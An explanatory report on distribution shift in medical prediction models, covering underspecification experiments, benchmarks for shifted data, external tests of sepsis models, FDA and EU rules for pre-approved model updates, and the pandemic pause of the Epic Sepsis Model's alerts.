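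D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in working systems by training each model several times, changing only the seed or another small detail. They confirmed that the versions scored almost equally on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which use data chosen to probe a particular weakness. If all the versions get worse by the same amount, the new data are harder, but if their scores diverge, the training procedure leaves important behavior unspecified.

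One medical example used the Veterans Affairs records of 703,782 patients to predict sudden kidney injury within 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's record in time order. The stress test focused on the timing of hospital routines. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine in the blood, which is routinely measured in the morning for most patients. An evening measurement often means that staff are worried. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but among patients with a creatinine measurement the rate was 5.4% between 6 a.m. and noon and 9.2% between 6 p.m. and midnight. A model can therefore use the hour as a clue, but that clue becomes unreliable if a hospital changes its routine.

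The team shifted the records to other times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. It scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how common the outcome is and expressed out of 100. A model scores higher when it catches more true cases with fewer false alerts. Within each six-hour block of the day, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.1 to 1.2 points on the original data. After both changes, the gap was 1.6 to 2.0 points, and every model had lost between 1 and 2.5 points.

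Those losses are modest, but the effect on individual patients is more concerning. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their random seed. When they moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra blood tests, 1,794 decisions flipped in one model and 1,970 in the other, but only 526 decisions flipped in both. The test set held about 333,000 early-morning creatinine measurements, so well under 1% of decisions changed in each model, but which patients gained or lost an alert depended largely on the arbitrary choice of seed.

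In a second example, ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more in AUROC on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. The unfamiliar set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but sample size alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

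Deleting the suspicious input may not be enough. A kidney model trained without the time of day scored 36.8, slightly above the reported range of 34.6 to 36.6 for the 15 original models, so that input was not necessary for accuracy. But the team could still recover the time of day from the model's internal values in 85% of cases, because the pattern of blood tests reveals it.

Averaging the copies is another common remedy. In an experiment with 50 image classifiers, the average of all 50 never did as well on pixelated pictures as the best single classifier. D'Amour and colleagues therefore prefer to pick the copy that does best under stress, which requires the team to know which stress matters. A team that doesn't know this can still average the copies, which at least avoids relying on the worst one.

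### How much accuracy natural shifts cost

Stress tests use changes that a researcher invents or selects. From 2021, several groups collected datasets for comparing methods on shifts that occurred naturally. WILDS (2021) has ten, including tissue slides from new hospitals and photographs from new wildlife cameras. Models did substantially worse on the new sources, and training methods designed for robustness did not close the gap. Wild-Time (2022) has five datasets ordered by date, on which performance fell by 20% on average.

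Two benchmarks from 2023, TableShift and WhyShift, focus on tabular data, the kind that most hospitals and lenders use. On TableShift's 15 prediction tasks, some special training methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new data, but they also lowered accuracy on the old data. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model predicts better on new data. In WhyShift, concept shifts were the most common kind of shift. This may explain the disappointing results, since many of the methods assume that some relationship between inputs and outcome stays fixed.

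The shifts in TableShift are fairly abrupt, such as a move to a new region. Most models in use face slower change, and Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) built the *TabReD* benchmark to study it. They first examined 100 datasets that researchers had been using to compare models for tables. Eleven leaked information about the answer. Of the datasets without such faults, 53 probably changed over time, but only 15 recorded the dates needed to test a model on a later period. Researchers had been splitting nearly all of these datasets into training and test sets at random.

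A random split makes the task too easy when conditions vary from day to day. Suppose a model predicts how long grocery deliveries take, and snow slows them all one Tuesday. A random split puts that Tuesday's deliveries in both the training and test data, so the model can learn that the day was slow. In real use, it would have to predict Tuesday's deliveries from Monday's records.

*TabReD* contains eight datasets with dates, covering tasks such as predicting delivery times, insurance sales and loan defaults. To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues tested four types of model on three splits by date and three random splits of the same size, repeating every test with 15 seeds. Scores were generally worse on the date splits. They also varied more from seed to seed, as expected from the work on underspecification.

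Splitting the data by date instead of at random changed the gaps between models and their order more than it changed which model came first. XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets. Random splits had also overstated the performance of TabR, which looks up similar past cases before predicting. In the full comparison by date, an ensemble of simple neural networks with a special encoding for numbers had the best average rank, at 2.4, where 1 is best. The three boosted-tree methods averaged 2.9 to 3.4, a single network with the same encoding 3.8, a plain network 5.0, and TabR 6.0.

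Rubachev and colleagues suggest that looking up old cases fails because the cases go out of date. That is plausible, but their datasets also have many noisy and overlapping inputs, which could make the search return cases that aren't really similar. None of the datasets are medical, so the ranking may not hold in hospitals.

Later work on the same benchmark has produced small improvements. *TabDivER* (2026) selects a more varied set of past cases for pretrained models to use. On six of the datasets, it raised the average AUROC of two such models by about 0.005 and lowered that of a third by 0.003. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports that boosted trees remain competitive when developers refine the training process, and that TabM, a recent neural network, also performs well. It adds that methods for adapting to a new setting typically need data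 from that setting in advance. Developers can't get such data when the new setting is next year, as they can when a hospital adopting an existing model supplies its own records.

### Two sepsis models at new hospitals

The results of moving a sepsis model to a new site can vary widely. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many groups have built models to predict it because treatment works better the earlier it starts. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) took neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV, a public American dataset of intensive care stays, and applied them unchanged to 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Every hour, the models predicted whether sepsis would begin within six hours. Their AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held back from training and 0.67 in Berlin.

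Staff would notice the difference mainly as extra false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 80% of sepsis cases and each alarm silenced further ones for four hours, a patient without sepsis set off 0.06 alarms an hour in the American data and 0.14 in Berlin. For 20 such patients, that is about 29 false alarms a day in the American data and 67 in Berlin.

Part of the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 comes from how the researchers scored the model. Patients without sepsis have no onset, so the researchers had to choose where to end those patients' records. Both scores include the calm last hours before discharge, when such patients are easy to recognise. When the researchers instead ended these records at times matched to the septic patients' onsets, the American AUROC fell by 0.06, the Berlin one barely changed, and the loss shrank to 0.11. In earlier tests, the researchers had measured losses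 of 0.07 and 0.09 on two other European datasets and 0.10 on another American one.

The definition of sepsis also differed between the sites. The usual definition requires a laboratory culture as a sign of suspected infection, but the Berlin data had no cultures, so the researchers used at least three days of antibiotics instead. Only 74% of the septic patients in the American data had been on antibiotics that long, so the rest would not have counted as septic under the Berlin definition. Differences in patients, record-keeping and the timing of blood tests may have contributed too, and the study can't separate these causes.

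In a side check worth copying, the researchers scored the model on predictions up to 100 hours ahead, far too early for specific signs of sepsis. On the Berlin data, the AUROC dropped towards 0.5, as it should. It stayed higher on the American data, which suggests that the model had learned general signs of poor health or habits of the original hospital. A developer could run this check before release without data from a second site.

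Sepsis Watch, a neural network used routinely at Duke University in North Carolina since 2018, did much better when tested elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021 and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Such results are uncommon, according to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, and a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic did substantially worse at an outside health system.

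The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives details for each department. Precision is the share of alerts that are right.

| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity when precision is 20% | Precision / sensitivity at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 76% | 20% / 84% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 71% | 19% / 82% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 27% | 13% / 91% |
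| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 61% | 18% / 86% |

Green had the highest AUROC but the lowest sensitivity at a precision of 20%. Sepsis was much rarer there, so even a low false alarm rate produced many false alerts for each true one. At the 0.6 threshold, precision was about 20% at Akron City and 13% at Green. It would have been 6% at Green if only the sepsis rate had differed, but the model also ranked patients better there. A team that looked only at the AUROC would have expected the model to work best at Green, where requiring 20% precision would have meant missing almost three quarters of septic patients.

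The Ohio and Berlin scores come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that Duke built a far better model. Ranking patients was easier in Ohio because emergency departments see many people who are plainly not septic, whereas everyone in intensive care is seriously ill. Valan and colleagues could also apply the definition of sepsis used at Duke to the Ohio records, and they counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours instead of six.

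It isn't clear whether Sepsis Watch lost accuracy in the move from Duke to Ohio. The preprint gives the model's original AUROC as 0.882 on one set of Duke patients and 0.943 on a later set, then as 0.83 in the discussion, citing Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The Ohio results are a clear gain or a slight loss, depending on which figure they are compared with. Three of the preprint's authors work for Cohere Med, and Valan and colleagues disclose that other authors wrote software licensed to the company.

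Some of the subgroup results are based on few patients. At Wadsworth, the AUROC was 0.974 for Black adults and 0.926 for white adults, but Black adults made only 279 visits. If sepsis was as common among them as in the department as a whole, the 0.974 is based on about five cases.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Comparisons across very different models suggest that the model with the best ordinary test score also tends to do best after a shift, which would reduce the need for special tests. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised 75.9% of ordinary test pictures and 25.9% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual settings. BiT, a larger model trained on far more data, recognised 86.2% and 52.0%. TableShift found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary tabular data were generally more accurate on shifted data too.

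The trend helps little in choosing among models with similar scores. In D'Amour and colleagues' genetic experiment, 1,000 models predicted the pressure inside the eye from age, sex, body mass and 129 genetic variants. Each variant came from a cluster that people tend to inherit together, so it could be replaced by another from the same cluster. The models did about equally well on British people, but their scores varied widely on people of other ancestry. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

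Fifty retrained copies of ResNet-50 gave a similar result. Their accuracy varied by 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated pictures but by only about 0.1 points on ordinary ones, no more than chance would produce. Because the copies had no real differences in ordinary accuracy, a strong correlation was hardly possible. These experiments therefore don't contradict the broad trend, but they show that it stops holding when ordinary scores are close.

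Some exceptions involve larger differences. The sepsis networks beat logistic regression on the American data under every scoring method, but in Berlin the regression performed nearly as well and sometimes better, perhaps because the networks had learned more patterns specific to the original hospital. WhyShift found that the trend weakened in tables with strong concept shifts. This makes sense, since learning the old relationship very precisely helps a model little once that relationship changes.

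A reasonable practice is to use ordinary accuracy to discard models that are clearly worse, then choose among the rest by testing them on data from a later period or another site. The simplest model is worth including in the second test even if it had slightly lower accuracy in the first.

### What a pass allows, and how to set limits from it

D'Amour and colleagues emphasize that stress test results apply to an individual trained model and should not be credited to the training method. Refitting produces new weights and may settle arbitrary choices differently, so a refitted model needs its own stress tests even if nothing else has changed.

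The number of test sites also limits what a team may conclude. If a model would fail at a share f of all hospitals, its chance of passing at n randomly chosen ones is

(1 − f)ⁿ

With four hospitals, this chance stays above 5% until f reaches 53%, so four passes out of four are compatible with failure at half of all hospitals. Thirty passes out of thirty would lower that 53% to about 10%. The Ohio departments belong to one health system and were not a random sample, so their results are weaker evidence about hospitals elsewhere than the formula suggests. No number of passes on past data can rule out a future change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

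The results are still useful after release because they show how much variation is normal. For the earlier hospital with 80 predicted outcomes a month, an alarm set at a shortfall of 24 would go off falsely about once in 740 months if the count varied only by chance. Suppose tests on past months show that the count typically misses the prediction by 12, instead of the eight expected from chance, because seasons and staffing also vary. The same alarm would then go off falsely about once in 44 months. The team would have to raise the limit to 36 to keep false alarms as rare as intended.

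Tests with altered inputs can set alarm limits that a team can monitor without outcome data. Suppose a team deletes creatinine values at random and finds that the model's sensitivity falls to 77% when 10% are missing and to 68% when 30% are missing. If the hospital has agreed on a minimum sensitivity of 75%, the alarm for missing values should be set at about 14%.

Hospitals should choose the alert threshold only after clinicians have checked, during a silent trial, that the flagged patients are worth reviewing, as Valan and colleagues advise. At Akron City, a threshold of 0.1 would have produced 147 alerts a day, about 2% of them correct, and a threshold of 0.6 would have produced 29, about 20% of them correct. A live count of alerts is also useful because workload estimates can be wrong. In one place the preprint lists seven alerts a day at Akron City with a precision of 20%, which is probably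 an error, since the department had about six septic patients a day and catching three quarters of them at that precision takes about 24 alerts.

How long a silent run needs to last depends heavily on how quickly a site collects true cases. Estimating a sensitivity of around 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 of them. Akron City would collect that many in about 40 days. Green had only 240 in two years, so it would have to accept a rougher estimate or pool its data with the other departments.

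The silent run is also the last period before alerts can influence outcomes, so a hospital should save both the predictions and the outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of the launch at Duke, warns that any retraining of Sepsis Watch will have to account for the treatment its alerts prompt. If the ratio of observed to predicted cases drops after launch, comparing it with the saved records can help the hospital find out why, though patients and care may also have changed.

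## Approving updates in advance: the US rule for medical devices

A refitted model needs its own stress tests, and if it legally counts as a medical device, its maker may also need permission to release it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants this permission. Since the end of 2022, a law has let manufacturers get it in advance by describing future changes in their application to sell the device.

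### Why makers leave their models alone

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than a predictive model, which may need updating when its patient population changes. If every update requires a new submission and another wait, the maker has a reason to put it off. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026 and that makers generally lock such models once they are on sale.

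A locked model can lose accuracy for years without the FDA noticing. *AEGIS* points out that the agency's adverse event database does not capture gradual decline, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A score that drifts slowly, as EuroSCORE did, might never cause a reportable incident.

Letting makers change their models freely would also be risky. Refitting the lung transplant model every quarter, for example, ruined its calibration. A company that made the same mistake could send the miscalibrated model to every customer at once.

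### The law and the three parts of a plan

Congress addressed this with the predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak model approved by promising to improve it later.

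The law also limits how competitors can use an updated device to get their own devices cleared. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A competitor that compares its product with an updated device must use the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, updates that the FDA had never examined individually could become the standard for someone else's device.

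The FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, its final guidance on plans for AI devices, in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Both versions recommend the same three parts for a plan, which the 2024 version sets out in detail.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects. It also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.

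The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, which the maker sets before seeing any results. In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Like the new guidance for American banks, this guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal consequences. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction. The plan permits repairs but does not require them, so a maker that never uses its plan does not violate it.

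### An update from trigger to rollback

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points.

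The plan specifies what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data or a date. When that happens, the maker retrains the model and keeps the test data away from the developers. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several hospitals that did not supply the training data.

To pass, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity must be above 87%. A version that detects 360 of 400 test episodes meets the sensitivity requirement, because its interval runs from about 87.1% to 92.9%. Detecting 90 of 100 gives the same measured sensitivity, but the interval starts at 84.1%, which is too low. Even with 400 episodes, a model whose true sensitivity is 90% would meet the requirement only about half the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,050 episodes.

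The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. If the maker compared it only with the previous one, sensitivity could fall by two percentage points at each update and still stay within the margin every time. After five updates, it would have fallen from 90% to 80%.

If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. If the version passes, the maker updates the label with the new performance figures, informs users and documents the change in its own records. It does not have to send the FDA a new submission.

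The FDA's example ends with the release. On rollback, the FDA only asks makers in its 2024 guidance whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends more, including releasing updates in stages where appropriate and setting rollback rules beforehand. In the FDA's example, the maker could restore the old version if sensitivity in live use fell below 87%. But if the maker released the update because of drift, the old version had already drifted, so it may be safer to restrict the software or switch it off.

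A real update followed much the same path. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The developers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update did not unacceptably worsen results for any of the subgroups they examined.

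### Changes that need a new submission

The FDA's other examples show where a plan stops.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity maintained | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones that meet the camera specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
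| Ventilator settings advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Better detection and more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the first example, the retrained model can predict instability, although nobody had planned this. The maker cannot advertise the ability because the plan contains no method for testing it.

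In the stricter ventilator example, the plan covers the change, but the maker has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer), so the update no longer follows the protocol. This could easily happen to a real maker if hospitals replaced the laboratory test its protocol relied on. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

### How many devices have plans

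Few makers have used the option so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues called this a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

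Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. A more recent review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, used data up to April 2026 and found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The two counts can't both be right if they use the same definitions, because the 15 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 37, more than the review's total of 34. Inconsistent public records are probably part of the reason. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the conflict by hand. They also counted 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, but that total seems to include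 devices without AI.

Most changes in the radiology plans involve retraining on new data, making the software work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. The public summaries contain much less about monitoring, and none describes continuous monitoring of performance or gives a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The reviewers scored the summaries from 0 to 8 for completeness, and the average was 5.

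The plans may contain this information, since the FDA recommends that makers send the agency their triggers and monitoring arrangements. But it recommends that the public documents describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. A maker could follow that list and publish nothing about monitoring. The FDA also lets makers withhold trade secrets, but that seems a weak reason to leave out a drift threshold, which reveals very little about how a model works.

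Hospitals need to know about updates because a new version can change how many alerts their staff receive. Dabek and colleagues found that 74% of the plans described how the maker would notify users. Of these, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the software, which a nurse on the ward would be more likely to see. Over half used more than one method.

### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

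In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. The request, which imposes no duties on device makers, followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisers. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included performance metrics, sources of data after release, how people interact with the device, and what should trigger a response.

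The next major document was a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the FDA (2026) issued on August 18, 2026. Its topics include monitoring after release, and it suggests that makers could rerun benchmark tests on modified devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. Some of its ideas may also apply to predictive models, but it does not settle how closely makers should monitor those models.

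Businesses want any new rules to leave room for investment. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports matching the evidence required of a device to how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

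### The European Union's version

In the United States, each sector's regulator makes its own rules, whereas the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems in many sectors, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. In the EU, medical devices must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation.

The EU AI Act also lets providers get some changes approved in advance. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. The device regulation has no exact equivalent of a substantial modification, so makers may have to judge the same update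 under two different tests.

The Act is stricter than the FDA's guidance about maintaining systems in use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to remain accurate and robust throughout their life. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The FDA, by contrast, writes that it "anticipates" such monitoring and leaves the details to each plan.

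These European duties do not yet apply to makers of medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but under its original timetable, the high-risk rules take effect for AI in medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a reform that would add change control plans to that law as well. Regulators elsewhere may follow. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed a document on how agencies can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

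### Are the plans too narrow?

Some makers want to avoid repeat reviews altogether. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the company already had a clearance for a similar product. In return, the company would have to monitor its devices after release, train users and be open about performance. The FDA refused the petition. The radiology reviewers think this suggests the agency still prefers change control plans, and they want it to authorise a plan only if the company publicly reports its monitoring and triggers.

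*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises the more basic objection that plans cover only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing changes to innovative devices is often impossible. The FDA argues for narrow plans because it has to judge safety before the changed device exists. It considers most changes to a device's approved uses too hard to assess that far ahead, but accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

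This limits the repair of drift less if a maker has to foresee only the repair and not the cause. A plan could let the maker reset the model's intercept whenever the number of observed outcomes moved outside a set range around the predicted number, whatever the reason. That seems to fit the FDA's category of performance improvements based on new data from the same kinds of patients and inputs. Such a plan would have corrected much of EuroSCORE's drift even if nobody had predicted that anaesthesia would improve. It would not let the maker add a type of blood test that nobody had thought of when writing the plan.

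In a sudden crisis, the acceptance test may be a bigger obstacle than the list of changes. If the maker of the intensive care alarm could collect 100 new test episodes a month, it would need more than ten months to reach 1,050. The maker could include a quicker emergency test in its plan, with fewer episodes and a wider margin, but the FDA would have to accept in advance a greater risk of releasing a worse model.

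## The Epic Sepsis Model: paused in the pandemic, then rebuilt

A hospital can stop using a model in a day, without waiting the months its maker may need to test an update. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses were getting too many. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, had sold the same model to hundreds of other hospitals. The model had been poor at ranking Michigan's patients by sepsis risk before the pandemic, and nobody has shown that it got worse in 2020, so the pause isn't clear evidence of distribution shift.

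### What version 1 was built to predict

Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, although a hospital group in Colorado already had a licence for it in 2017. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, and Epic built it on records from three health systems. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 throughout a patient's stay. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

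Every hospital used the same weights, so a hospital unhappy with its alerts could change the threshold or switch the model off. Recalibrating the score would have had the same effect on alerts as moving the threshold.

The choice of outcome caused deeper problems. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as septic if hospitals had billed for sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, partly from medicines they had already ordered.

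Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, found an early problem with the model in data from 8,206 hospital stays in Colorado in 2017. Its AUROC was 0.73, clearly better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score, but it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had ordered the first lactate test, a blood test they often order because they already suspect sepsis. The model did not run in those hospitals' emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay.

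### Michigan's test on patients from before the pandemic

The best-known evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis (67%).

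The model flagged 18% of stays and caught 843 septic patients. Flagging the same share at random would have caught about 460. But staff were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so clinicians would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one they might otherwise have treated late.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the set-up hypothetical and said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a success. The study's threshold of 6 lies within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases, and the AUROC, which covers every possible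 threshold, would still have been 0.63.

The disagreement about what counts as sepsis, and when it starts, is harder to settle. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition of sepsis. Timing made a large difference. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated version 1 on 77,582 Michigan stays in three ways, each time using the highest score in the period.

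| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of septic stays, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a precision of 5% is about what random alerts would achieve.

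The model is probably a little better than the 0.47 suggests. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, which left the model little information and few chances to produce a high score, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days. Even so, most of the model's apparent skill came from scores produced too late to help.

### The first wave at 24 hospitals

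Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts in four health systems as the pandemic arrived. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Week starting, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
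|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 10% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 14% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 14% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 15% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients fell by 35%. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, that fall alone would have raised the share by a factor of 1.53, to 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in alerts.

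This split assumes that the patients who stayed away would not have triggered any alerts. If they would have triggered alerts at the usual rate, their absence should have cut the daily total to about 620. The remaining patients would then have produced roughly 740 more alerts than expected, rather than 410. The actual excess is probably between those two figures, since people who come in for planned surgery are usually healthier than other inpatients but sometimes trigger alerts.

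Sicker patients could explain the extra alerts without any fault in the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues note that more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave moved to intensive care or died. A covariate shift of that size would raise the number of alerts even if each score still indicated the same risk of sepsis.

The study did not measure how many alerts were correct, so its counts are consistent with precision having fallen, held steady or improved. Suppose 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, as in the earlier Michigan study. That would be about 114 of the 953. When the total rose to 1,363, precision would have fallen to 8% if the number of correct alerts stayed at 114, held at 12% if it rose to 164, and improved to 18% if it rose to 250.

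### Why Michigan paused the alerts, and who noticed

After nurses reported too many alerts, the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, describe it in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus that antibiotics do not treat.

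That would be a concept shift, which is medically plausible, but the letter gives no figures for it. The model had also flagged other lung problems as sepsis. MedCity News (2021) quotes a doctor whose patient had a fast-worsening lung disease. The patient's shortness of breath and rapid heartbeat set off two or three sepsis warnings a day, and the nurses kept wondering whether they were failing the patient.

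Pausing the alerts was probably sensible regardless of whether their accuracy had changed. As Wong, Cao and colleagues point out, even correct alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of staff, and hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis. The hospital also lost little by pausing them. In the 2018–2019 data, the model flagged about 22 stays a day and found about four patients a week whom staff had not treated in time. The pause therefore removed the chance to treat at most about four patients a week sooner, and fewer if nurses were already ignoring the alerts.

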